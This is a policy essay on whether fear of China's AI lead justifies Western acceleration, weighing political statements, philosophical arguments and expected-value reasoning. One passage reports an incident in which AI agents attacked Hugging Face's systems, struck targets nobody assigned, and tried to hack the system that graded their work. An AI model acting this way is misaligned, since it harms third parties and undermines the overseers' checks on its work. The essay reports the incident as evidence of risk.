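# Is fear of a rival's AI lead a sound reason for Western governments to accelerate?

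## The argument and the dispute over it

The race argument is the claim that a country should speed up its development of artificial intelligence (AI), or avoid slowing it, because a rival will otherwise get ahead. In Western politics the rival is nearly always China. President Trump, members of his cabinet, senators of both parties and technology lobbyists have all used the argument to support policies ranging from repealing safety rules to building power plants. Acceleration is the general word for such policies. It covers any measure meant to make a country's AI advance faster than it otherwise would, including removing or refusing safety rules.

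The fullest official statement of the argument is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July under the heading "Winning the Race". It opens with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction, which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, annotated in its *Noteworthy* (2025), justifies this goal by arguing that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". The White House compared the contest to the space race and concluded that American companies "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape".

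Vice President J.D. Vance had already made the point to foreign leaders in Paris that February. He said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, cite a starker remark. Vance feared that if America paused to work on safety, Americans might "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI under the influence of the People's Republic of China.

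Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied the argument to the armed forces in a strategy memo of January 9, 2026 from the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name for itself. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He asked his commanders to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in military hands within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute. The race he described is largely to put AI to use first, and he wrote of "adversaries" without naming China.

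Senators from both parties have made the argument. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, called a hearing for May 2025 on how to remove restraints on AI companies. He said the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025). Afterwards he said that losing would be "catastrophic", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, had made a similar argument in late January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that was cheaper to develop than its American competitors. "If America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere," he told the Senate, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader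 Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*. But the two disagreed about what the government should do. Cruz asked for fewer rules, while Schumer asked for new legislation and public investment.

### Who competes, and over what

The contest is over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is a program that has learned its skills from large amounts of text, code and images instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips and is also needed to run the model. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. They are stored as a computer file, so anyone who copies them has the model. Some companies keep their weights private and sell access to the model over the internet, while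 others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

*Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI build most of the American frontier models. Google is the other large American developer. The Chinese companies behind them include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites JPMorgan analysts who judged that Moonshot's and Z.ai's open-weight releases in the summer of 2026 "landed close to the US capability frontier" while costing much less to run. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in presenting Chinese models as competitive, though JPMorgan also said that the United States still leads in capability. The size of that lead depends on whether it is measured in months of model capability,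 computing power, or how widely people and firms use AI.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, doubts that the two countries are running the same race, because their goals for AI differ so much. He explained this in *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), an episode of the New York Times podcast *Interesting Times with Ross Douthat*. If he is right, a single ranking of who is ahead may leave out what each government is trying to achieve.

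According to the podcast's description of the episode, the United States and China are the only two countries that currently matter in shaping AI. America's allies do little frontier development of their own, but they buy AI, regulate it and host data centres for it. The White House wants them to build on American technology. Vivek Chilukuri, one of the researchers who annotated the plan for CNAS, saw a tension between that wish and public talk of "dominance", since foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies. The race argument applies to these governments indirectly. A European minister who drops a safety rule because of China has few frontier developers at home to speed up. Dropping the rule may lower costs for American companies or help local firms adopt AI sooner, and either might be worth doing. But the lead at stake is mostly America's, and the minister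 would have to explain why protecting it serves their own country.

AI may develop into artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match capable humans in all cognitive work, or superintelligence, which would greatly exceed them. Both matter to the argument because they would make a lead in AI more valuable. Schumer called AGI the "ultimate goal" and thought that China reaching it first would matter far more than DeepSeek's success. Arbel and Tokson, who reject the idea of a race, agree that the strategic advantages of superintelligence could be enormous. But they dispute that anyone could use it safely before solving alignment, and they call deploying it before then "extraordinarily reckless".

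They worry about loss of control, meaning that AI systems would act against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot correct. A limited version of this has already happened. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written two months later by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), reports that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack into the system that graded their work. People eventually stopped them, and the economic damage was small. Amodei worries that a group with the same faults and more ability could take over machines across the whole internet within six to twelve months. That is one executive's forecast, and he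 offers no calculation for it. The incident itself is better evidence, because it shows that a leading American company failed to keep its own agents within their task. Governments considering acceleration have to count that kind of failure among the risks.

### The dispute of September 2026

On September 11, 2026, Amodei called on AI companies, including his own, to slow the pace at which they improve their models. He cited the Hugging Face attack and said that progress had become drastically faster since the summer because AI had begun to do much of the work of building its own successors. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Two days later, Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it there, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". The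 same day, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, warned on CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). On September 15, Johnson ruled out a moratorium on development because "then we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). Beijing's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of fear-mongering and vicious competition. Chinese analysts whom Qi interviewed saw the executives' proposal as a tactic by American companies to get everyone else to slow down while they kept going.

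The two American sides were partly arguing about different proposals. Johnson was answering a call for a halt, and wanted to resist Congress "imposing some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Amodei had written that pacing, his word for running frontier development below its maximum speed, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He had also anticipated the objection about China, arguing that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. But he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down as well.

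Johnson's own position was milder than his remark about losing the edge. He told reporters that companies that want to slow down should do so, and he favoured independent auditors and more transparency from developers. Fear of China alone doesn't seem to explain that combination, because a month's delay loses a month of progress whether a company chooses it or Congress orders it. Johnson could reply that a company can speed up again as soon as a Chinese competitor draws close, while a law may take a year to repeal. That is a fair point about how to write a law, but a legislator could address it with an expiry date or a clause that suspends the limit if the lead shrinks, so it does not show that every binding limit would hand the lead to China.

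### Speeding up, carrying on and stopping alone

Much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish three policies. A government can speed up its AI industry, keep its present pace and rules, or stop its own development while the rival continues. Most statements of the race argument describe the dangers of stopping alone, but many of the people who make them then recommend speeding up.

In the American debate, the word "moratorium" has referred to two opposite proposals. In 2025 industry groups wanted a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which a trade association's leader, quoted by Arbel and Tokson, called "important in the race against China". Congress removed that measure from a budget bill. Fear of China has also been used as an argument against the other moratorium, a halt to AI development itself, which Johnson opposed in 2026.

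Rejecting the third policy does not establish the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country is eight months ahead in model capability and that its rival advances at a steady pace whatever the leader does. If the country stops alone for a year, it ends up four months behind. If it carries on, it stays eight months ahead. If it also repeals a testing rule that would have delayed its companies by one month, it ends up nine months ahead. Avoiding the halt therefore preserves twelve months of progress, while repealing the rule adds only one. A defender of the repeal must show that this one month is worth more than the testing, and the harm of falling four months behind has no bearing on that.

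Defenders of acceleration have a good answer if the rival is gaining, because a leader that keeps its current pace may slowly lose the race. In the same example, a rival that closes the gap by one month every quarter would draw level in two years, and the leader would then have to speed up just to keep its position. But this argument depends on a trend, which can be checked, and defenders still have to show that the particular measure would add enough speed to matter. The choice of measure also matters because issuing permits for new power plants and waiving a safety test might both accelerate AI, but only the waiver removes a check on the model itself.

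It is not always clear whether a government is accelerating or carrying on as before. Refusing a new safety rule for the sake of speed is a form of acceleration, even though nothing changes from one day to the next, because companies move faster than they would under the rule. The refusal therefore needs the same justification as other forms of acceleration. And if Amodei is right that AI is now speeding up its own development, progress will quicken even if a government leaves its rules unchanged.

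A country could also slow development without stopping it, either alone or together with others. The Action Plan leaves some room for this. In it, the White House attacks red tape, but also tells federal agencies not to interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" and promises to monitor AI for unforeseen risks. Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is "worth having". They object to talk of a race because it presents deregulation as necessary, when it is one option whose benefits and drawbacks a government can weigh, as it does for medicines or cars. On that reading, the two sides disagree less about whether a lead is valuable than about how valuable it is and what it is reasonable to give up for it.

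Someone who has to judge the race argument when a politician or a company offers it for a particular policy therefore needs answers to these questions:

1. What are the argument's premises, and does the conclusion follow from them?
2. Would China go ahead anyway if Western countries held back?
3. How large is the lead, on a stated measure, and how long will it last?
4. What have earlier technological leads been worth to the countries that held them?
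5. Could advanced AI be an exception, and give one country an advantage large enough to dominate all its rivals?
6. When is racing the rational choice, given what speed costs in safety?
7. What would the proposed policy do to the lead?
8. Is the speaker giving a reason or an excuse?
9. If the full argument fails, what does a weaker version of it still justify?

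## Writing the argument out premise by premise

"If we don't build it, China will" is a prediction about China, and on its own it recommends nothing. Suppose a minister proposes to repeal a rule that makes AI companies test their models before release, and gives China as the reason. Written out in full, the minister's argument would run roughly like this:

1. If the rule stays, China is more likely to get ahead, on some stated measure.
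2. If China gets ahead, we will suffer a particular harm.
3. Repealing the rule makes that harm less likely, by an amount worth having.
4. The repeal does less harm of its own than it prevents.

Politicians usually describe the harm without saying how much a policy would reduce the risk. Schumer and Cruz, for example, warn about what would happen if China took the lead, but they don't say how far any particular bill would change the odds of that. It is also often unclear which harm a speaker means, because people use the same slogan for at least four different arguments.

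### Four arguments behind one slogan

| Argument | Claim | What its user must prove | Policy it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | Someone will build it anyway, so our part changes nothing | A rival would build the same thing about as soon, and holding back would have no other good effects | Not stopping alone |
| Rival power | A rival with better AI would gain power over us | A lead in AI turns into power, and the policy affects who has the lead | Whatever protects the lead at the lowest cost, which may or may not be speed |
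| Better hands | The technology is safer, or better used, with us | We are more careful or more benign than the rival, and would stay so while hurrying | Staying ahead, with our safeguards in place |
| Room for care | A lead gives us time to make AI safe | We would spend the lead on safety, and the rival could not catch up first | A lead, joined to a commitment to slow down at a stated point |

The no-difference argument rests on the replacement premise, the claim that if we hold back, someone else will do the same thing anyway. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often described AI development as unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He was forecasting that nobody would impose a pause, which doesn't show that a pause would achieve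 nothing. Because he was a senator, his forecast was also partly about his own choice.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the rival-power argument when he wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote him as capturing the essence of the case for racing. They note that a country in a race can improve its position either by not slowing itself or by trying to slow its competitor. Export controls, legal limits on selling advanced chips abroad, are an attempt to slow the competitor. Better protection of model weights against theft would also help keep a lead, and neither measure requires anyone to drop a safety test.

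Altman and Amodei have both used the better-hands argument, saying that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, similarly sees a moral contest beneath the military and economic one. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* reports a related objection about companies, that calls for restraint mostly discourage the most careful developers, so reckless ones get there first. The claims about countries and companies are separate, because a country might use AI decently and still have companies that lose control of it. If a government argues that it is more careful than its rival but waives its own safety checks, it also removes some of the evidence for its argument.

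In the room-for-care argument, the lead matters because the leader can later give some of it up. A country eight months ahead could spend six months on testing and still be in front. If it never slows down, the lead has produced no extra testing. *In defense of the arms races that end arms races* includes a version of this argument, in which the more responsible competitors win and then cooperate to slow the riskiest work. The same post says it may make sense to start a race you expect to win now if a nastier one is otherwise inevitable later. Anyone who relies on this claim has to show that the later race is inevitable and that starting early would not just add a second race.

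### Someone else will do it anyway

The no-difference argument is much older than the dispute over AI. In 1975 the British philosopher Jonathan Glover published *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that his country would do better not to carry out this research but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he doesn't. People were defending British arms sales to South Africa in the same way. Glover points out that if this is a good excuse, it is hard to think of a wrong act it would not excuse, since even a hired killer could say that someone else would take the job.

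Glover thought we should judge acts by their consequences, so he could not simply dismiss the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway. He answers that being replaced is only one consequence of refusing. A scientist who refuses the job can do something useful instead, and may make weapons research a little less respectable among his colleagues. If he accepts it, he will look like a hypocrite when he campaigns against such work. Some of these side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls them spirals. For example, when fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, and then even fewer people buy it. In AI, the side effect to look for is the rival's reaction, since one country's decision to speed up may persuade the other to do the same.

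Glover does not think side effects always settle the matter. A scientist nobody listens to, with a large family and no other prospects, might achieve nothing by refusing. He also rejects the reply "what if everyone did that?" In a balance of terror, a state that ignored how others would react might conclude that it should disarm, and it could be destroyed if it disarmed alone. Defenders of racing can fairly use that example against anyone who wants a country to act as though its rivals will do the same.

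A weaker version of the excuse is that one's own part makes too little difference to matter. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who each steal a villager's lunch. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No bandit noticeably harms any one villager, but the villagers still lose their lunches. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the damage. By the same reasoning, a government that waives one safety test cannot treat the added risk as zero just because it is a small part of the world's total, and a critic of acceleration cannot treat one extra month of lead as worth nothing.

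Bernard Williams made the excuse harder to resist in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), written with J.J.C. Smart. George, a newly qualified chemist with small children and poor health, cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man without such scruples, who will probably push the research along "with greater zeal". Williams thought a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good they produce, would have to tell George to accept and would find the answer obvious. Williams doubted that it was obvious. In his view, each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and a theory that leaves this out cannot make sense of a person's integrity.

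That objection carries less weight for a government, which has to answer to its citizens for the threats it fails to prevent as well as for its own acts. But the case for George taking the job is that he would do the work more slowly than the other man. Similar reasoning might justify a cautious AI company in working at the frontier if that kept a reckless one out. It wouldn't give the company a reason to work faster, because the older colleague is worried that the other chemist would pursue the work too eagerly.

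The arms trade offers real cases. Tony Blair, then British prime minister, said in July 2002 that if Britain closed its defence industry, the result would be "that someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* quotes this as an example of the excuse. Whether the prediction is true depends on the product. According to the Stimson Center's *If we don’t sell it, someone else will* (2023), a country that changes supplier may need new spare parts, training and maintenance, and its new weapons may not work with its old ones. Many countries make small arms, so a buyer can easily find another supplier, but few make advanced fighter aircraft. For AI, the corresponding question is how soon a Chinese company could match the particular capability a Western one gave up.

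In *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, the philosopher James Christensen calls Blair's kind of defence the inconsequence argument. He distinguishes harms that replace one another from harms that add up. A regime that buys a set of weapons from one country does not buy the same set from another. But several countries can invite the same tyrant to an arms fair, and each invitation is a further insult to his victims. The harms of AI development mostly add up. If an American company trains a dangerous model, Chinese companies do not cancel theirs, so two models might escape control. It would be different if only the first superintelligence mattered, because one country's success might then settle the outcome for everyone.

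Christensen also examines a version of the better-hands argument in *The Morality of Substitution Intervention*. British ministers said that arming Saudi Arabia during its war in Yemen gave them influence, which they used to encourage it to obey humanitarian law. Christensen observes that this argument works only if whoever took Britain's place would have restrained the Saudis less. He accepts that such arguments can succeed. If a man is going to fire at a terrorist in a crowded market whatever you do, it may be right to throw him the more accurate of two guns. But he puts the burden of proof on the supplier, who must do enough more good than the replacement would to make up for the harms of the sale. In Britain's case, these harms included weakening the Arms Trade Treaty and losing the chance to press other sellers to stop. He concludes that Britain had not plausibly done enough good.

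An AI company that claims to be more careful than its competitors has to make a similar calculation. It has to weigh the good its safety work does against any harm it causes by speeding up the whole field. Its burden of proof may be lighter, since building AI is not wrong on its face the way arming a brutal regime is.

British MPs often combine the two defences. *They say*, from the Campaign Against Arms Trade, gives their usual reply, that there would be "no shortage of less responsible countries" ready to sell. But the two defences don't fit together well, because the technology is safer with us only if we would behave better than our replacement, and in that case our part does make a difference.

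The replacement premise weakens a reason to abstain when a rival is nearly certain to step in, would do so about as soon and with about the same results, and our restraint would not have influenced it. If the rival would need two more years, holding back delays the technology by two years. But even a perfect replacement shows only that abstaining is pointless. If the outcome will be the same whatever we do, going faster won't change it either. A reason to accelerate has to come from some difference between our having the technology and the rival's having it, and anyone who argues only that our choice makes no difference has denied that such a difference exists.

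### What the case for racing assumes

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the rival-power argument in its most ambitious version. A country races to AGI, on their definition, when the goal of getting there before others is the main thing driving its decisions about AI. They find four assumptions behind the view that it should:

1. Developers can build AGI, or something similarly powerful, soon.
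2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough to dominate all rivals.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other actor is already racing to AGI, or probably will.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first grant all four premises for the sake of argument and still reject racing, because none of the premises addresses the harm racing could do. If hurrying makes a catastrophe likely enough, a country that is right about China's intentions can still be worse off for trying to beat it.

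Defenders of the argument can reply that slowing AI development could slow safety work too, because alignment researchers need powerful models to study and such models may eventually do some of the research themselves. That is a good reason to doubt that every month of delay produces a month's worth of safety progress, but it does not justify skipping tests on a model that already exists. Defenders can also point out that earlier AGI would mean earlier cures and faster growth, and that AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a large one.

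The same paper distinguishes a national version of the argument from a moral one. The national version requires only that racing would benefit the country itself. The moral version requires that the world would be better off if that country won, which depends on how it would use its power compared with the rival.

Mateusz, in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, divides the case differently. He first asks whether AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage, whether it would be good for America to have one, and whether America could get it soon enough to justify the investment. He then asks whether trying is still America's best option once its rivals have reacted. He thinks people usually debate this last question while taking the answers to the others for granted. Separating it out is useful because a country can extend its lead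 over a rival and still be worse off than if it had chosen another strategy.

Evidence that China is racing would support one of the argument's assumptions, but it wouldn't show that racing is beneficial. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares AI developers to cities that are each hauling a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can do the same. A horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city learns little about what is in its own horse by watching other cities haul theirs in. The comparison doesn't prove that a city should leave its horse outside, because a city that does so will end up weaker if the horses hold treasure. The decision still requires an estimate of how likely the horses are to hold treasure or soldiers.

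### Races with and without a finish line

A decisive advantage would also give the race an end. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that nobody runs a GDP race because there is no point at which a country has won it. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes Washington's strategy as depending on such an endpoint. The strategy's premise is that the first country to reach AGI wins a permanent advantage, and its conclusion is that the only rational course is to go as fast as possible while denying China chips.

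In *AI Race*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch call this a definite race. Like a marathon, it has a clear finish line, the runners' positions before the end hardly matter, and nobody can reverse the result. An indefinite race has no finish line, each competitor's position matters throughout, and a loser can recover. Their example is the battleship race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, in which each side could respond when the other built a bigger ship.

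Prasad and Welch think AI is an indefinite race, and conclude that the United States must always stay ahead. If China drew level and its leaders expected to fall behind again, they might decide that this was their moment to attack Taiwan. This worry is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on superintelligence, but it does depend on Chinese leaders believing that a brief advantage in AI would help them win a war. The same fear of losing their chance could also make a growing American lead dangerous. Prasad and Welch mention that Japan's leaders attacked the United States in 1941 partly because they expected to become ever more dependent on it. Chinese leaders might reason the same way if their country were falling further behind each year. Prasad and Welch make an exception to their advice if safety concerns "become overwhelming", but do not say how anyone would recognise that point.

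Scott Alexander doubts that the word "race" fits most technologies. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he notes that Edison and Ford got rich, but that all developed countries now have electricity and cars, and that neither invention changed the balance of power. A country two years behind usually has slightly worse equipment. Nuclear weapons were an exception because a country either had them or didn't. He argues that AI would resemble them only if it passed a threshold and then improved itself so quickly that a gap of months became unbridgeable overnight. Nobody would then have time to correct its faults, so anyone who expects this should be very worried about alignment. He accuses some people of inconsistency because they treat AI as an ordinary technology when discussing safety but as a decisive one when discussing China.

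*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives some support to this charge. It finds that people who expect AI to let one country dominate and people who fear extinction largely agree about how fast and how far AI will develop. But Alexander says little about the possibilities in between. He concedes that an ordinary lead "might tip the balance of a badly timed war", which is the case that troubles Prasad and Welch. He was also sceptical that AI would speed up its own development, which Amodei now reports is happening. That makes the comparison with electricity less reassuring, though it strengthens his point about alignment.

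The value of an extra month depends on the kind of race. If there is a finish line, an extra month decides the outcome when the rivals are less than a month apart and otherwise changes nothing. In a race to stay ahead, each month helps a little. Anyone who insists that there is a finish line should also be able to describe what happens after it. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks what good it would do to reach AGI first and then wait while the rivals catch up. Arbel and Tokson answer that the only lasting victory would be to conquer China, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission, and that politicians who want this should say so.

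### Counting what the policy changes

The comparison between rival dominance and catastrophe can be worked through with invented numbers. Suppose that a policy of acceleration would cut the chance that the rival comes to dominate from 20% to 17%, and would raise the chance of a catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of control over AI, from 5% to 6%. Treat these as separate outcomes and leave out all other effects for now. Let D stand for how bad rival dominance would be, and C for how bad the catastrophe would be. The policy prevents three percentage points of one and adds one point of the other, so it pays if

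0.03 × D > 0.01 × C, which means D > C ÷ 3.

Rival dominance therefore has to be more than a third as bad as the catastrophe. Someone who thinks it half as bad should support the policy, and someone who thinks it a tenth as bad should oppose it, even if they agree on every probability. The answer moves as the estimates change:

| Chance of rival dominance | Chance of catastrophe | Acceleration pays if rival dominance is |
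|---|---|---|
| 20% → 17% | 5% → 6% | more than a third as bad as the catastrophe |
| 60% → 57% | 5% → 6% | more than a third as bad |
| 20% → 17% | 5% → 7% | more than two-thirds as bad |
| 20% → 19% | 5% → 6% | worse than the catastrophe |
| 20% → 19% | 5% → 7% | more than twice as bad |
| 20% → 17% | 5% → 4.5% | bad at all |

Tripling the total risk of rival dominance, from 20% to 60%, does not change the answer, because the policy still removes only three percentage points. A politician who frightens an audience with the whole 20%, as though the policy would eliminate it, makes acceleration seem worthwhile even if dominance is only a twentieth as bad as the catastrophe. Critics can make the opposite mistake by blaming the policy for the full 6% chance of catastrophe, although 5% existed without it. Dominance would then have to be twice as bad as the catastrophe before acceleration seemed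 worthwhile.

The total can matter indirectly. If the policy removed a fixed share of the danger, here 15%, then a 60% chance would fall by nine points and the threshold would drop to a ninth. But that assumption about how the policy works needs its own evidence.

Each of the four arguments is a claim about these figures. If our choices made no difference, neither probability would change, and acceleration would gain nothing. The rival-power argument is about how much acceleration lowers the chance of dominance and how bad dominance would be. People who say that AI is safer in our hands, or that a lead leaves room for care, may expect the chance of catastrophe to fall too, as in the last row, because a careless rival could also cause one. If they are right, there is no trade-off. If the rival responds by hurrying too, the gain may shrink while the danger grows, as in the second-to-last row.

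How bad dominance would be compared with a catastrophe depends partly on values. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, has called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. *China won't win the AI race* describes the Chinese state as only "mildly more authoritarian" than the American one. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also be permanent, while people living under foreign domination might one day escape it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid lagging behind a rival. Even a policy that removed the entire 20% chance of rival dominance, but raised the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, would be worthwhile only if dominance were more than half as bad as catastrophe.

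The calculation should also include other benefits. If earlier medical advances were worth as much as avoiding a fifth of a percentage point of catastrophe risk, the threshold in the original example would fall from a third to just over a quarter. No one can estimate these quantities to a fraction of a point. If the policy might lower the risk of rival dominance by one to five points and raise the risk of catastrophe by half a point to three points, the threshold could be anywhere from a tenth to three.

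A government should also compare acceleration with its other options. Suppose that better protection of model weights would cut the chance of rival dominance from 20% to 18% and leave the chance of catastrophe at 5%. If the government can adopt only one of the two policies, choosing acceleration would make rival dominance one percentage point less likely and catastrophe one point more likely than choosing better protection. Acceleration would then be the better choice only if rival dominance were worse than catastrophe.

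## Checking whether the rival would go ahead anyway

"China will build it anyway" combines three claims: that China is pursuing the same thing as the American companies, that it would carry on if Western countries slowed down, and that it would carry on at the same speed whatever they did. The second claim is enough for someone who opposes a unilateral stop, but the case for accelerating also depends on China not speeding up in response, since that would leave the West with little extra lead.

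### What China is aiming at

The Chinese government wants to lead in AI. In July 2017 it published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. People disagree about whether it is racing for superintelligence or competing mainly to make AI cheap and put it to use everywhere.

The state's plans fit the second view better. China's legislature approved a new Five-Year Plan in March 2026. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI in it, against six in the 2021 plan. Much of the material on AI concerns AI+, a programme for applying AI in science, industry, public services and government. On AGI, the plan only encourages researchers to explore "pathways" towards it, and the government's annual work report does not mention it.

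*Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) finds the same pattern in earlier documents. Chan thinks Chinese officials doubt that today's methods will soon produce AGI, expect to catch up quickly if America gets there first, and see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. He also argues that the Chinese term usually translated as AGI often means only AI that isn't limited to one task. But the People's Daily article he cites for this also calls it "strong AI" and says it generalises as people do, so the two meanings may be close. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke also wrote in The Wire China in September 2025 that China was not racing to AGI and that they saw no sign of a crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb.

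The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues the opposite, partly from the same evidence. Chan notes that the 2017 plan mentions general AI once, in passing. Jamestown treats that mention as the start of a policy that continued with a state-backed institute for general AI in 2020, several local programmes, and Xi Jinping's call in April 2025 to "win the advantage" in AI. Much of this is inference, and Jamestown concedes that Xi's 2018 speech on AI never used the term. Its argument that frontier research and wide adoption support each other is more convincing. A government that wants general models running its factories and ministries has good reason to want the best models it can get.

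Chinese companies are more open about their aims. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI", and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that AI would advance from AGI to a superintelligence that improves itself. In September 2026 Wu said the path was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors, according to *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews. Alibaba had already tried this. *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), a company release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, describes a month of fully automated runs in which Alibaba's best model completed 33 rounds of improvement and raised its score on an index of model ability from 40 to 45.

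Alibaba's AI plans are large, but its timetable is not rushed. It intends to train models with five to ten trillion parameters, up from 2.4 trillion in its best model now. It also wants more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. By comparison, SpaceX hopes to have over ten gigawatts of AI computing in 2027, according to ABC News' *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans* (2026).

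Figures for national spending are rough because state and company budgets overlap. *China’s Accelerated Rise in AI Power and Global Competition* cites a Bank of America projection of 600 to 700 billion yuan (under $100 billion) in Chinese AI spending for 2025, with up to 400 billion yuan coming from the government. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) reports that four American companies have announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026. The one-year difference between these figures is far too small to explain the gap.

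China may be spending less because it can't buy the chips. In that case its interest in cheap, widely used AI would be a way of coping with export controls, and it might race as soon as it could. Brookings accepts that necessity is part of the reason. But when Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip makers. A government that thought superintelligence was close and would decide everything would probably have bought every chip it could.

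Several Chinese companies are trying to build superintelligence. The state encourages them but is relying mainly on the adoption of AI, and it is not acting as though a lead of a few months would decide the outcome. That weakens the argument that America must hurry to reach superintelligence before China does. It is less reassuring to people who worry about Chinese power in general, because a model good enough to run a factory could also help an army.

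### If Western countries slowed down

China would almost certainly continue if Western countries slowed down alone. Whatever American laboratories do, the government hopes that AI+ will raise productivity, and the companies want to make money. Alibaba already wants to grow faster than it can. According to 叶 (2026), in *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时*, a report in a Chinese business newspaper, Wu blamed this on worldwide shortages of data-centre equipment, and the company's data-centre chief said that almost none of its chips were idle. If a Western slowdown reduced orders for the same scarce equipment, Chinese companies might even speed up.

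Fear of losing control of AI is unlikely to hold China's leaders back much, though they have endorsed human control in principle. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 asks developers to keep AI under human control at all times, and in November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that people should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. When Xi spoke about safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, a leading safety researcher joked that his remarks "could have been written by me".

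That remark comes from *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), who found a different attitude at lower levels. People close to the regulators told them that "safety" mostly means security and control of information. Laboratories treated safety as following rules, and few prioritized the risk of losing control of AI. The word "controllable" is also ambiguous, because the Five-Year Plan applies it to technology that doesn't depend on the United States.

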